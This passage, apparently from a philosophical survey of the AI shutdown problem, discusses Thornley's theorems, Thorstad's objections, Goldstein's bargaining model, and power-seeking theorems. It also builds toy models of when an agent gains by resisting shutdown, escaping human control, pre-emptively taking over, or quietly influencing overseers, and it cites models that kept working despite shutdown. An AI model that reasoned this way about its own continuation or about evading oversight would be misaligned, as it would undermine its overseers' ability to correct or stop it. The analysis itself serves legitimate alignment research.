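Thorstad applies the same idea to Thornley's theorem. When he tells his dog to drop something, the dog drops it, even though it would otherwise prefer to eat it. The dog's preference *given the request* differs from its preference without one. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to Thornley's model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it chooses whether to prevent the button press, cause it or leave it alone.

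He thinks this changes two things. First, the request is evidence that continuing to run could be disastrous, so the agent may come to prefer shutdown. All six of Thornley's assumptions still hold, but the theorem's other case then applies, in which the agent tries to bring about its own shutdown. Thornley counts that as a failure, but Thorstad doesn't if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe. Second, the request becomes part of each future, and an agent that respects people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it. This violates Thornley's third assumption.

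How much the request matters depends on how much the agent cares about what it reveals. Suppose shutting down is worth 0 to the agent and running on is worth 10, minus 100*w* if there is a disaster for people, where *w* is the weight it gives to human welfare. Suppose also that it puts the chance of disaster at 1% before the request and 30% after it. (These numbers are made up to test the argument.)

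| Weight on human welfare (*w*) | Value of running on before the request | Value of running on after the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −20 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | −5 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 7 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

The request makes the agent prefer shutdown only if *w* is above 1/3. If the agent thinks the person is poorly informed, and so puts the chance of disaster at only 5%, *w* must be above 2. As in the off-switch game, to prefer shutdown the agent has to care about people and believe that the person has good grounds for asking.

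For an agent with no concern for people, a request can make resistance *more* likely, because the agent can still infer from it that a shutdown is probably coming. Suppose the agent gains 10 by continuing to run and loses 1 by resisting. If the chance of shutdown is 5%, resisting gains it at most 0.5, which is less than the 1 it loses. If a request raises that chance to 90% and resisting would cut it to 50%, resisting gains it 4, which is more than the 1 it loses. An agent whose own project would be ruined by the disaster is an exception, because it has a selfish reason to heed the request. Thorstad points out that an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many goals.

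Thorstad accepts that Thornley's theorem may describe the language models that, in one experiment, kept working on a task when nobody had told them to allow a shutdown. But he thinks an agent that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which isn't perfectly obedient but won't eat him. He is right that anyone who predicts catastrophic defiance has to defend an assumption about the agent's concern for people, and Thornley's theorem doesn't include one. But some concern may not be enough to prevent such defiance, since the agent with *w* = 0.1 cares about people and still prefers to keep running at a 30% risk of disaster. A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár addresses which desires training is likely to produce.

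### Caring about results but not about how long it runs

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that would be safe to shut down even if they did not care about people. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between any two in which it runs for different lengths. If the fact-finding agent would stop running at noon either way, it would prefer finding five facts to finding four. But it would have no preference between finding four facts and stopping at noon, and finding five thousand and stopping at midnight.

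These preferences are incomplete, so Thornley's second theorem doesn't cover them. People often have incomplete preferences too. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, but prefers mint chocolate chip to plain mint. If pistachio and mint were equally valuable to this person, they would prefer mint chocolate chip to pistachio. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean only that the agent would choose at random between the two.

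When the agent is unsure how long it will run, Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, it will maximise expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the probability of running for each length of time. It will act as if it were certain that nothing it does can change when it will stop running.

Suppose a trading program earns $10 a day. If it does nothing about the switch, there is an 80% chance that its owners turn it off after one day and a 20% chance that they do so after two. By giving up $1 of its first day's earnings, it can hide from them and reduce the 80% to 10%. (This example is new.)

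| Act | Total if it runs for one day | Total if it runs for two days | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | $10 | $20 | $12 |
| Hide from its owners | $9 | $19 | $18 |

An ordinary maximiser hides, because $18 is more than $12. Thornley's agent compares the acts separately for each length and leaves the switch alone, because hiding costs it $1 whichever the length. In the inequality (*p* − *r*)(*V* − *S*) > *c*, it acts as if *p* and *r* were equal, so it doesn't resist if resisting has any cost. If hiding earned it an extra dollar whichever the length, it would hide, but only to get the dollar.

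The program still earns as much as it can for however long it runs. So an agent can pursue a goal competently without preferring to survive, even when surviving would let it achieve much more. Arguments that an agent will want to survive because survival is useful assume that the agent ranks longer futures against shorter ones.

Whether an agent would *keep* such preferences is less clear. Someone could offer certain agents with incomplete preferences a series of trades that leaves them paying for something they could have had for free. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan and stick to it, like the resolute chooser in Gallow's paperclip puzzle. Some philosophers consider sticking to such a plan irrational, but Thornley points out that engineers only need it to be possible.

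To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues lower the reward when an agent keeps choosing futures of the same length. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate and does best by choosing at random. They tested this in gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves around collecting coins and can step on a button to make the game last longer. They scored each agent on *neutrality*, which is highest when it is equally likely to end up with each available length, and on *usefulness*, the coins it collected as a share of the most it could have collected in the time it ran. Thorstad reports that in the latest of these tests, led by Carissa Cullen and published in 2026, the trained agents came close to the best possible result on both.

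This is encouraging evidence that the behaviour can be trained, but only in a very simple setting. The agents had one obvious way to prolong the game, and the reward was designed to make them indifferent to using it. An agent in the wider world might delay shutdown in ways that look nothing like the button.

Thorstad's own objection is that these agents give up too much performance. In his example, a game lasts two moves unless the agent steps on a button, which adds three more. A neutral agent uses the button only half the time, however many coins it could collect in the longer game. If the short game yields at most one coin and the long game 100, an agent that always extends the game collects 100, while a neutral one averages 50.5. Both score 100% for usefulness, because the measure compares each run only with other runs of the same length. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues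 know about this gap, and he suggests reading them as accepting some loss of performance for the sake of safety. He thinks whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how serious the problem of resistance is.

The loss matters less when people decide how long a machine runs. A company that wants its trading program to work for another day can leave the program on, and it will try to make money that day too. The loss is greatest for a machine that has to keep itself going, such as a rover on another planet that must recharge before nightfall. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a rover with these preferences has no reason to spend effort preventing it. Its designers could count only a press of the button as a shutdown, so that the rover would keep its battery charged. But then it might also have reason to resist people who tried to stop it by cutting its power.

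## When resisting people leaves more open than complying

Most agents in this debate, unlike the ones Thornley proposes, have preferences between longer and shorter futures, so they may have a reason to resist shutdown. But an agent that wants to keep its options open can lose them either by complying and being shut down or by resisting and failing. Resisting leaves more options open only if the agent is less likely to fail if it resists than to be shut down if it complies. Even then, resisting may require giving up too much to be worthwhile.

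### One inequality for both premises

The model below combines the threat premise with the cost premise. The model and the figures later calculated from it are new illustrations, not taken from the literature.

An agent can comply with people or resist them. Its unhindered future is worth 1 by its own desire function. Being shut down is worth *s*, whether the agent complied or resisted and failed. If it complies, people shut it down with probability *h*. If it resists, it succeeds with probability *q*, but it gives up *c* in time, resources or anything else it cares about. It also loses *w* for the harm it does to people, where *w* is zero if it doesn't mind harming them.

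In the earlier inequality, (*p* − *r*)(*V* − *S*) > *c*, this makes *p* equal to *h*, *r* equal to 1 − *q*, *V* equal to 1 and *S* equal to *s*, and it adds *w* to the right side. Resisting is therefore better exactly when

(*q* + *h* − 1)(1 − *s*) > *c* + *w*.

Resisting raises the agent's chance of keeping its future from 1 − *h* to *q*, an increase of *q* + *h* − 1. The agent values that future more than a shutdown by 1 − *s*.

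### Three cases

Suppose people have already ordered a shutdown and will certainly carry it out unless the agent stops them (*h* = 1). Resistance works one time in five (*q* = 0.2), and shutdown is worth nothing to the agent (*s* = 0). The left side is then 0.2, so the agent should resist if the attempt sacrifices less than a fifth of the value of its unhindered future. Resistance will probably fail, but complying would leave the agent with nothing.

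Suppose people rarely interfere, so *h* = 0.05, and the agent would beat them nine times in ten if it resisted. The left side is −0.05(1 − *s*), which is negative for any agent that prefers running to being shut down. Resisting would double the agent's chance of losing its future, from 5% to 10%. The agent should comply even if resisting has no other drawback, and so should an agent that cares only about keeping its options open.

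In the third case, others would carry on the agent's work. A research program's goal is for a disease to be cured, and the laboratory will replace the program with one that is nearly as good. People have ordered the shutdown and resistance again works one time in five, but *s* is now 0.9. The left side is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the program should comply if resisting would set its goal back by more than 2%. If its goal is instead to find the cure *itself*, the first case applies, because a successor's discovery wouldn't achieve that goal.

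### Control over an agent that keeps running

In these cases, an agent that people leave running has all it could want from them. Real overseers usually do more than hold a switch. They may limit what a machine can spend, check its work and forbid some of its plans. Suppose a future under this kind of control is worth *k* to the agent, instead of 1. If successful resistance ends human control for good, resisting is better exactly when

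*q*(1 − *s*) − (1 − *h*)(*k* − *s*) > *c* + *w*.

Take the people who rarely interfere, with *h* = 0.05, *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.

| Value of running under human control (*k*) | Most the agent would give up to end that control |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | Nothing |
| 1 | Nothing |
| 0.9 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.425 |

The agent has a reason to revolt once control reduces the value of its future by more than about 5%, even though people would hardly ever shut it down. The top row represents an agent that people help more than they hinder.

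If the agent avoids one shutdown but then returns to running under control, it gains *k* instead of 1. With *k* = 0.5, the most it would give up to avoid a shutdown already ordered falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Tight control therefore weakens the case for avoiding a single shutdown and strengthens the case for escaping control altogether. But tight control is usually also harder to escape. If restrictions take a tenth off the agent's future and cut its chance of ending them from 90% to 50%, the left side is about −0.36, and the agent should accept them.

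### Dodging one shutdown and taking over in advance

An agent ordered to shut down doesn't have to forecast what people will do, because they have told it. It also only has to get past whoever controls one switch, and only once, like the chess robot that locks the door for an hour. An agent that moves against people before they threaten it risks a future it might well have kept anyway. It must also stop everyone who could interfere later, which is likely to lower *q* and raise *c*, and to raise *w* if it minds harming people at all.

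*h* alone has a large effect. Suppose shutdown is worth nothing and resisting takes away a tenth of the agent's unhindered future, harm included.

| Chance that people close off its future | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 5% | No chance is high enough |

Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that writers on the risks of general AI have neglected the possibility that a machine comes to see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately tries to eliminate them. This slightly overstates the neglect, since Bostrom mentions eliminating potential threats. Such a machine wouldn't need a strange goal, but either it would have to be in one of the upper rows of the table, or people would have to restrict it so much that it had little to lose.

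Resisting can leave more open than complying when an agent cares about the distant future. The risk that people will close off its future may be negligible over an afternoon but overwhelming over a century. If that risk is 5% each year, it reaches 40% over ten years, 64% over twenty and 92% over fifty. An agent that cares only about how things stand in twenty years would therefore raise its chance of keeping its future from 36% to 90% with a plan to resist that works nine times in ten.

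But an agent can also comply for now and resist only when an order comes. Let *q*′ be its chance of success at that point, and suppose that shutdown is worth nothing, resisting does not itself reduce the payoff, and one success permanently ends the threat of shutdown. Resisting now is worth *q*, and waiting is worth (1 − *h*) + *hq*′. If the odds of success stay the same, waiting is always better unless interference is certain. Over twenty years, a 90% chance of success today is a reason to resist now only if the agent expects less than about an 84% chance when the order comes. Anyone who predicts a pre-emptive takeover therefore has to explain why the agent's odds would get worse. Two possible reasons are that people may be easier to defeat before they suspect anything, and that a rival superintelligence may emerge, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine.

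### People as a danger and as a help

*The Veto Variable*, an unreviewed preprint by Aaron Kingsley Clark, argues that the threat premise holds for nearly any goal that takes time. An agent that needs ten years loses something if people stop it in the fifth, whatever it is working on. If people can override an agent before it finishes, the amount it expects to achieve falls by the probability of an override times the loss the override would cause, and this reduction grows as people become more ready to intervene. Clark answers Gallow that the argument doesn't draw the agent's desires from any distribution, so a dispute over the right distribution can't affect it.

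The argument depends on several conditions. The agent must need to keep running to achieve its goal, which excludes goals it can delegate or set irreversibly in motion. The goal must not inherently require human welfare. The agent must also treat its goal as settled and give no weight to the possibility that people could correct its aims or its methods. Clark concedes that under these conditions the claim is "nearly analytic", meaning almost true by definition.

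The condition about correcting the agent excludes the uncertain robots of the off-switch game, and also agents that are sure of their goal but still make mistakes. Suppose an agent working alone ruins one project in ten. Its overseers catch eight in ten of those mistakes in time to fix them, but they also wrongly stop 3% of its sound projects. The agent succeeds 90% of the time without them and about 95% of the time with them. It would do better alone only if they stopped more than about 9% of its sound projects. Clark accepts that the discount can be negative for an agent like this, so that human override benefits it.

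*The Veto Variable* also tests whether AI systems can derive the argument themselves. Clark gave the premises, without the paper's vocabulary, to eight language models from different developers and collected 79 answers. In 76 of them the model concluded that possible intervention lowers what the agent can expect to achieve, and in 60 it added that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely or less effective. A single language model scored the answers. The results suggest that the inference is easy once someone supplies the premises, but Clark doesn't claim that they reveal the goals of any deployed system. One model twice declined to draw the first conclusion because the premises didn't say that people would ever use their power to intervene. This objection is reasonable, because the threat premise requires both that people can close off the agent's future and that they *might*.

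Gallow doubts the threat premise for a different reason: people may threaten the satisfaction of an agent's desires in some ways but promote it in others, depending on what the desires are. People may also give the agent more choices, as a city does for its mayor, and this benefit can outweigh a modest threat. Suppose an agent could choose among ten outcomes in a world with people and six in a world without them, and its desires for all the outcomes, including shutdown, are independent draws from one bell curve. On average, the best of ten draws lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of six lies 1.27 above it. The world without people would then be better for the agent on average only if people shut it down more than about 18% of the time. If the world with people offered twenty outcomes instead of ten, the figure would be about 32%.

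Nobody knows whether people would add outcomes on balance, and they might add mostly outcomes that the agent can't choose among. Someone who forces a decision on a machine by threatening to unplug it doesn't make it better off. But Gallow and Clark don't really contradict each other. Clark compares people who are more ready to intervene with people who are less ready, holding fixed everything they supply. Gallow asks whether the agent would be better off with people or without them. An agent could easily prefer less meddlesome people to the ones it has, and still prefer the ones it has to having none.

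Clark's own accounting supports this reading. It compares four responses to human override: accepting it, becoming indispensable, influencing people so that they intervene less, and removing them. Removing people ends the risk of an override but also the supply of electricity, hardware and repairs. Suppose people have a 5% chance of intervening, and intervention would destroy 80% of what the agent could achieve, so the discount is 0.04. If the things people supply account for 0.3 of what it could achieve, the agent would be 0.26 worse off without them, even if removing them took no resources and was certain to work. This argument for keeping people would weaken as the agent became better at supplying itself.

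Quiet influence does better by this calculation, but only slightly when the threat is small. With the same discount of 0.04, a campaign with a 50% chance of halving the risk is worth 0.01. A 1% chance that people discover the campaign and stop the agent outright cancels nearly all of that gain. Clark reaches the same conclusion about a well-behaved agent, arguing that people have so little reason to stop it that its incentive to manage them "vanishes in force".

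The same reasoning applies to an employee, a company or a government contractor, all of whom answer to someone who can stop them. They almost never try to eliminate that person, but many make themselves hard to replace, lobby, or withhold inconvenient information. Clark warns that people could likewise keep the formal right to switch machines off while gradually losing any real ability to use it. Machines could disempower people this way without openly resisting, through steps that each take little effort. But an agent that chose its steps separately would take each one only if the remaining threat was worth reducing further. An agent that planned to weaken people's defences and then remove the people wouldn't have to stop at that point, and Clark admits that comparing single moves can't represent such a plan.

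In an online discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a commenter considers the objection that this sort of reasoning proves too much, since people don't generally try to take over the world. The commenter replies that a unified human agent with enough power and no concern for others plausibly would try, but finds the outcome hard to predict if the agent isn't unified or has some concern for others. This reply seems right. Ordinary people hold back partly because they are weak and partly because they care about one another, so we can't infer much from their restraint about a powerful agent that doesn't care about others.

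### What a more capable agent would have to give up

An agent facing a serious threat still has to weigh the drawbacks of resisting. As Gallow's remark about billionaires illustrated, power can be worth having but not worth pursuing. In the model, *q*, *c* and *w* represent the difference between having a free future and pursuing one. The claim that the drawbacks shrink as intelligence grows applies differently to each of the three.

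Greater ability should usually raise *q*, unless people guard more capable machines more closely. It should also lower the part of *c* that consists of time and effort. Suppose a machine has a hundred hours to calculate digits of pi and would need one hour to disable its switch. Resisting would reduce the number of digits it calculates by 1%. If it becomes ten times faster at both jobs, disabling the switch takes six minutes, which is 0.1% of its time. Gallow's reply, that a cost is whatever the agent doesn't want, has little force against this part of the claim, because the machine in this example wants digits and resisting now loses it a smaller share of them.

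But more thought doesn't speed up every part of resistance. If the machine had to build its own power station before it could do without people, it might have to wait for concrete to set. Gallow's reply is also right about feelings attached to the act itself. A machine that hates interrupting its calculation or harming people may hate it just as much after it becomes brilliant. Greater ability can reduce *w* only by helping the machine find less harmful ways to resist.

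Gallow mentions another disadvantage of having more options: others may resent an agent that has more than they do and compete with it. This friction may be bad for the agent in itself, and it can also provoke interference that people hadn't planned. An agent that secretly copies itself as a precaution may raise its chance of being shut down from 5% to 50% once someone notices. It then has a good reason to resist, but it created that reason by copying itself, and a competent planner would have counted that risk against copying.

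An agent acts on its estimate of *q*, which may be wrong. Suppose people have ordered a shutdown that is worth nothing to the agent, and resisting reduces its payoff by 0.1. If the agent believes it has a 20% chance of success, it will resist, even if its real chance is 1%. Good locks stop such an attempt from succeeding, but they deter the agent only if it knows about them.

### Making a deal instead

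An agent that can negotiate has a third choice besides complying and resisting. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies the bargaining model of war, a standard tool of political science, to AI systems with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours. War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful division is always better for both than fighting. If each side has an even chance of winning everything and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original resources from war. Both sides therefore do better under any division that gives each of them between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of that range, 0.2, equals the share that war would destroy.

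People can also make deals with an agent they want to shut down. Suppose the agent they have ordered to shut down has a 20% chance of resisting successfully, and trying reduces its payoff by 0.05. If it doesn't mind harming people, resisting is worth 0.15 to it. Suppose people then promise to restart it later. If they would restart it even after it had resisted and failed, the promise must be worth more than 0.75 to make it comply, because the agent can resist first and fall back on the promise. If they would restart it only if it had complied, a promise worth more than 0.15 is enough. In both cases, the agent has to believe that people will do as they say.

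Goldstein thinks such deals would often fail between people and AI systems, partly because the two sides may disagree about who would win a war. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125%. The estimates could easily add up to that much, because no such war has been fought and a machine's scores on multiple-choice tests don't show how likely it is to win one. People may also refuse to believe that they need to bargain with a machine at all. Disagreement about the odds matters less when war would be more destructive, and it can't rule out a deal if war would destroy more than half the resources.

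The harder obstacle is that AI systems may keep getting stronger. Suppose they have a 20% chance of winning a war today and an 80% chance next year. Suppose also that war destroys a fifth of the resources, and that nearly all the benefit from those resources comes after next year. People can expect 0.64 of the resources' original value from a war today. If they wait, the systems can demand at least 0.64 next year, leaving people with at most 0.36. An agreement today that people keep 70% would be better for both sides than war, but the systems would have no reason to honour it once they were stronger. People therefore have a motive to strike first, which raises *h*. A machine that foresees this may strike before they do, although its growing strength also gives it a reason to avoid a fight for as long as possible.

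Goldstein believes an off-switch would be especially hard to bargain over, because a machine that accepts one becomes weaker in every later dispute. That would be true of a machine that had escaped human control and was negotiating its return, but it is less clearly true of one that people can already switch off. A machine already in that position keeps what it has by complying, and if it is treated well, it may have something to lose by trying to improve its position.

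A fight over one shutdown could also escalate. Goldstein describes a game in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies have held back partly by relying on limits that apply to both sides, such as sparing each other's civilians and cities. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, or anything similar, for people to spare in return. If so, an agent that wanted only another hour could end up in a struggle for control of everything. That risk should discourage it from starting a fight, provided it thinks that far ahead.

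Goldstein's argument assumes that the goals of AI systems and people conflict, partly because of instrumental convergence, so it doesn't independently support the threat premise. It is more useful for identifying what would keep a conflict peaceful. Goldstein recommends measuring AI systems' capabilities better, limiting how fast they improve, and giving them property and contract rights so they can trade with people. Trade would raise *k*, the value to an agent of continuing under the present arrangement. Slower improvement would give people less reason to strike early.

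These recommendations depend on war being costly to both sides. Goldstein excludes machines vastly more powerful than people for this reason, and compares their position to that of someone stepping on an anthill. If war destroys almost nothing the stronger side wants, there is almost no room for a deal. For an agent that is certain to succeed at no cost to itself, *q* = 1 and *c* = 0, and the original inequality reduces to

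*h*(1 − *s*) > *w*.

Any threat at all would then justify resistance, unless the agent gains enough from people's cooperation or minds harming them.

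## Whether the agent's desires must be indifferent to human welfare

An agent that minds harming people enough has no reason to fight them, even if it is certain to win and would give up nothing by fighting. A forecast of conflict with a very capable agent therefore depends heavily on how much the agent cares about people. Those who make this forecast usually expect the agent to want other things and to care too little about people to be kept from fighting them, rather than to hate them.

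### From useful power to catastrophic power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad, like Gallow, distinguishes having a use for power from pursuing it. He thinks the argument for existential risk needs a much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as power so far that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He thinks the leading defences of this claim don't establish it.

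Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits to sometimes bending these scruples, but not to abandoning them for a large gain. He assumes that the robbery would succeed, so the risk of failure doesn't deter him. In the earlier model of resistance, *q* is 1 and *c* is close to 0, so only *w*, the loss he would feel from harming others, deters him.

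Robbing the bank would serve one of Thorstad's goals but not his goals as a whole, and he finds the same gap in arguments about self-preservation. A utility function like Tarsney's closes the gap by covering every goal at once, but then one must know how much weight each goal has to tell whether seizing power is the agent's best course. In his paper on the shutdown problem, Thorstad points out that assuming agents place no value on human welfare for its own sake could yield the alarming conclusion, but he calls this a strong premise that doesn't follow from instrumental convergence.

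An agent can also care about people, but not enough to leave them in control. Thorstad describes two ways this could happen. The agent might regard the loss of human control as much less bad than it should, or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that loss. Suppose an agent values people's staying in control at 1,000 and each factory it builds at 1. It would then prefer to disempower people if that let it build 5,000 more factories. But if the total value it places on factories levels off at 500, no number of factories would outweigh human control. Neither problem arises for an agent that merely wants people to drink slightly too much green tea, which is Thorstad's example of a harmless flaw.

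### A world divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a model in which an agent takes resources from places it doesn't care about. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an act in each. Acts can consume resources or produce new ones. Resources include technology as well as energy and matter. The final state of each region adds some amount to the agent's utility. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region adds the same amount.

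A *cheap lunch* is a series of acts in one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces extra. The central theorem applies when the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch. If the agent can fit the lunch in with its other plans, and the proceeds would let it do better elsewhere than it could without outside resources, then every optimal strategy includes taking new resources from that region. This is because nothing that happens in the region can lower the agent's utility, and the proceeds raise it elsewhere.

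The theorem assumes both that the agent is indifferent and that extraction is a "cheap lunch". People also can't easily make extraction use more resources in this model, because what happens in a region depends only on its current state and the agent's actions there. A modeller could write human resistance into the region's rules, but would then have to decide whether extraction was still a cheap lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model covers other agents only if the first agent can predict the outcomes of its actions among them.

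The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because an agent that put a single solar panel on somebody's roof would have taken new resources from the region. To show an agent taking nearly everything, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use an example they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (disordered). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants to maximize the total number of 1s, weighted by region. If people live in a region with a weight of zero, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to turn into 1s, the agent burns all of the bits in their region except perhaps one.

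A further theorem does not require strict indifference. If the agent can gain more elsewhere than it could lose in people's region, every optimal strategy still includes taking resources from people. For example, suppose people's region has four 1s and six 0s, and the only other region has ten 0s and a weight of 1. These are the optimal outcomes, worked out here for the first time.

| Weight on people's region | What happens to people's ten bits | 1s in the other region |
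|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All burned | 10 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | The four 1s stay, the six 0s burn | 8 |
| Above 1 | All become 1s | 2 |

An agent with a weight of 0.4 cares about people's region but treats it exactly as an indifferent agent would. So indifference is sufficient but not necessary for the bad result. In the bottom row, the agent strips the other region to improve people's region. People may not like this improvement, since ten 1s are what the *agent* wants for them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think people would probably dislike it, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

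Thorstad objects that the theorems don't support this claim of independence. He also points out that somebody has to set the weights, and that human designers would presumably give their own region a large weight. He is right that the model offers no reason to expect a low one. But a large weight on a bad description of human welfare could still be disastrous. Soares and colleagues, for example, imagined an agent that drugs people to maximise their "internal satisfaction".

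Thorstad also suggests ways to make an agent less willing to sacrifice people for gains elsewhere. Designers could cap its utility, as in the factory example, or make it averse to risk. They could also have it multiply the value of each act by the probability that people would judge the act not to be catastrophic, or by the square of that probability. Suppose a harmless act is worth 50, and a takeover is worth 10,000 but has only a 1% chance of being judged not catastrophic. Multiplying by the probability leaves the takeover worth 100, so the agent still prefers it. Multiplying by the square reduces it to 1. But the agent would still choose a takeover if its value were high enough, so it seems safer to have the agent ignore acts whose probability falls below a threshold, as Thorstad also suggests. All of this requires an agent that estimates the probability honestly and keeps using the rule.

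Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a good argument that a machine would not leave us alone just because there is far more energy in space. An indifferent agent with an unlimited use for energy would take the Earth's as well, unless stripping the planet were not worth the trouble. They estimate that each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average around a hundred million joules in living matter. Like Bostrom's pi-calculating agent, theirs would cooperate with people only as long as it gained more that way than by force. But this reasoning applies only to agents whose goals are broadly scoped in Bales's sense, so that they always have a use for more resources.

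### What a random draw implies about people

An agent with randomly drawn desires isn't indifferent in this sense. Under Gallow's conditions, there is no chance that two worlds get exactly the same number, so the agent always has some preference about what happens to people. It is as likely to want them to do well as to want them to do badly, so *w* is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average is zero.

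How much this matters depends on how strongly the agent feels about people. Suppose resisting people would be worth 0.1 to the agent if harm to them didn't count, so it resists whenever *w* is below 0.1. Drawing *w* from a bell curve then gives the new figures below.

| Average of *w* | Standard deviation of *w* | Chance that the agent resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | Nearly 100% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 84% |
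| 0 | 1 | 54% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 2% |

When the agent's feelings about people are weak, it behaves almost as if it were indifferent to them. When those feelings are strong, the odds that it resists approach even, as they did for Tarsney's agents with strong feelings about seeking power. In the bottom row, the agent usually cares about people to some extent and rarely resists. Drawing the agent's desires at random rules out that last case by assumption, because a random draw favours no outcome over another.

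Caring about people also usually means consistently preferring worlds in which they do well. Suppose there are ten pairs of worlds, and the two worlds in each pair differ only in whether people do well. If the agent's desires for all twenty worlds are independent, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of preferring the better world for people every time, and the same chance of preferring the worse one every time. Nearly every random agent would want people to do well in some circumstances and badly in others, with no reason for the difference. Hardly anyone expects a real machine to have desires like that. They result from the independence condition, which also gave unrelated numbers to worlds differing only by a pebble.

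A more natural model is an agent that puts random weights on general features of the world, such as how many factories there are or how well people are doing. Suppose there are a hundred such features, with weights drawn independently from the same bell curve, and that agents with a positive weight on human welfare choose between two acts that differ by one unit in every feature. These agents care about people, but they choose the act that is better for people only about 53% of the time, because the other ninety-nine features usually decide the choice. This calculation is also new.

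This is close to what many people mean when they warn of an indifferent machine, but it assumes that human welfare is only one of a hundred equally important features. If people select and train a machine largely on how it treats them, human welfare may be one of very few important features.

### Decision rules that can be redirected

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli try to move closer to real training by dropping the requirement that an agent act optimally. They ask instead whether changing a setting, such as the agent's utility function or the reward engineers use in training, can *retarget* a decision rule, meaning redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

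The simplest example is a cut-down version of Pac-Man, in which the player can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple. Suppose the utility function gives death 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, so the player chooses death. Swapping the numbers for death and the cherry makes the player choose the cherry, and swapping those for death and the apple makes it choose the apple. So each assignment that leads to death has two partners that lead to survival, and no two such assignments share a partner. The player chooses death under two of the six possible assignments and survival under the other four.

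In general, if every setting that leads to one result can be matched with *n* settings of its own that lead to another, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the second result as to the first. The player's decision rule needn't be rational. A player that always chose the outcome with the *lowest* number would also die in two cases out of six. The theorem wouldn't cover a player that always went left, because changing the numbers couldn't redirect it.

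Turner and Tadepalli also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects treasure in a series of rooms. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so rewarding it for items found elsewhere cannot redirect it there. A better explorer can learn to leave. If it stays in the first room for a key because keys earn more than swords, swapping the two rewards makes it leave to find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be easier to redirect, and that advanced training will therefore produce agents that seek power for most settings of the reward.

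The property Turner and Tadepalli identify is real, and it is a large part of what makes a training method useful. But "most settings" includes settings that no engineer would choose. A taxi could go to thousands of addresses, but it usually takes its passenger to the one she wants. A forecast based on counting settings therefore needs a further argument that engineers choose badly, or that the machine ends up with a goal other than the one they chose. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results aren't a cause for concern if the machine shares human interests.

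### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, allow for training that works. They assume that the agent learns some goal for which its behaviour in training was the best possible. Usually many goals meet this condition. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit this training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

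Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else. They assume that it never visited the shutdown state in training, and that it can't get from the new situation to any state it did visit. Rewards are never negative, and the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. Their proof works by swapping rewards:

1. Take any goal that fits the training and makes shutting down the best choice in the new situation.
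2. Pick a *recurrent state*, which is one the agent can reach from there and return to again and again.
3. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for the recurrent state. Neither state came up in training, so the altered goal fits the training just as well.
4. Compare the two choices again. The agent visits the recurrent state repeatedly, so the larger reward is now worth more there than it was at shutdown, and the agent does better by carrying on.

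Suppose the discount rate is 2/3, and the agent can reach the recurrent state in one step and stay there. Its visits are then worth as much as three visits at full value, because 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3. If shutdown has a reward of 8 and the recurrent state a reward of 2, carrying on is worth 6 and the agent shuts down. After the swap, carrying on is worth 24 and shutting down is worth 2. (Both sides also carry the same discount for the first step, which makes no difference.)

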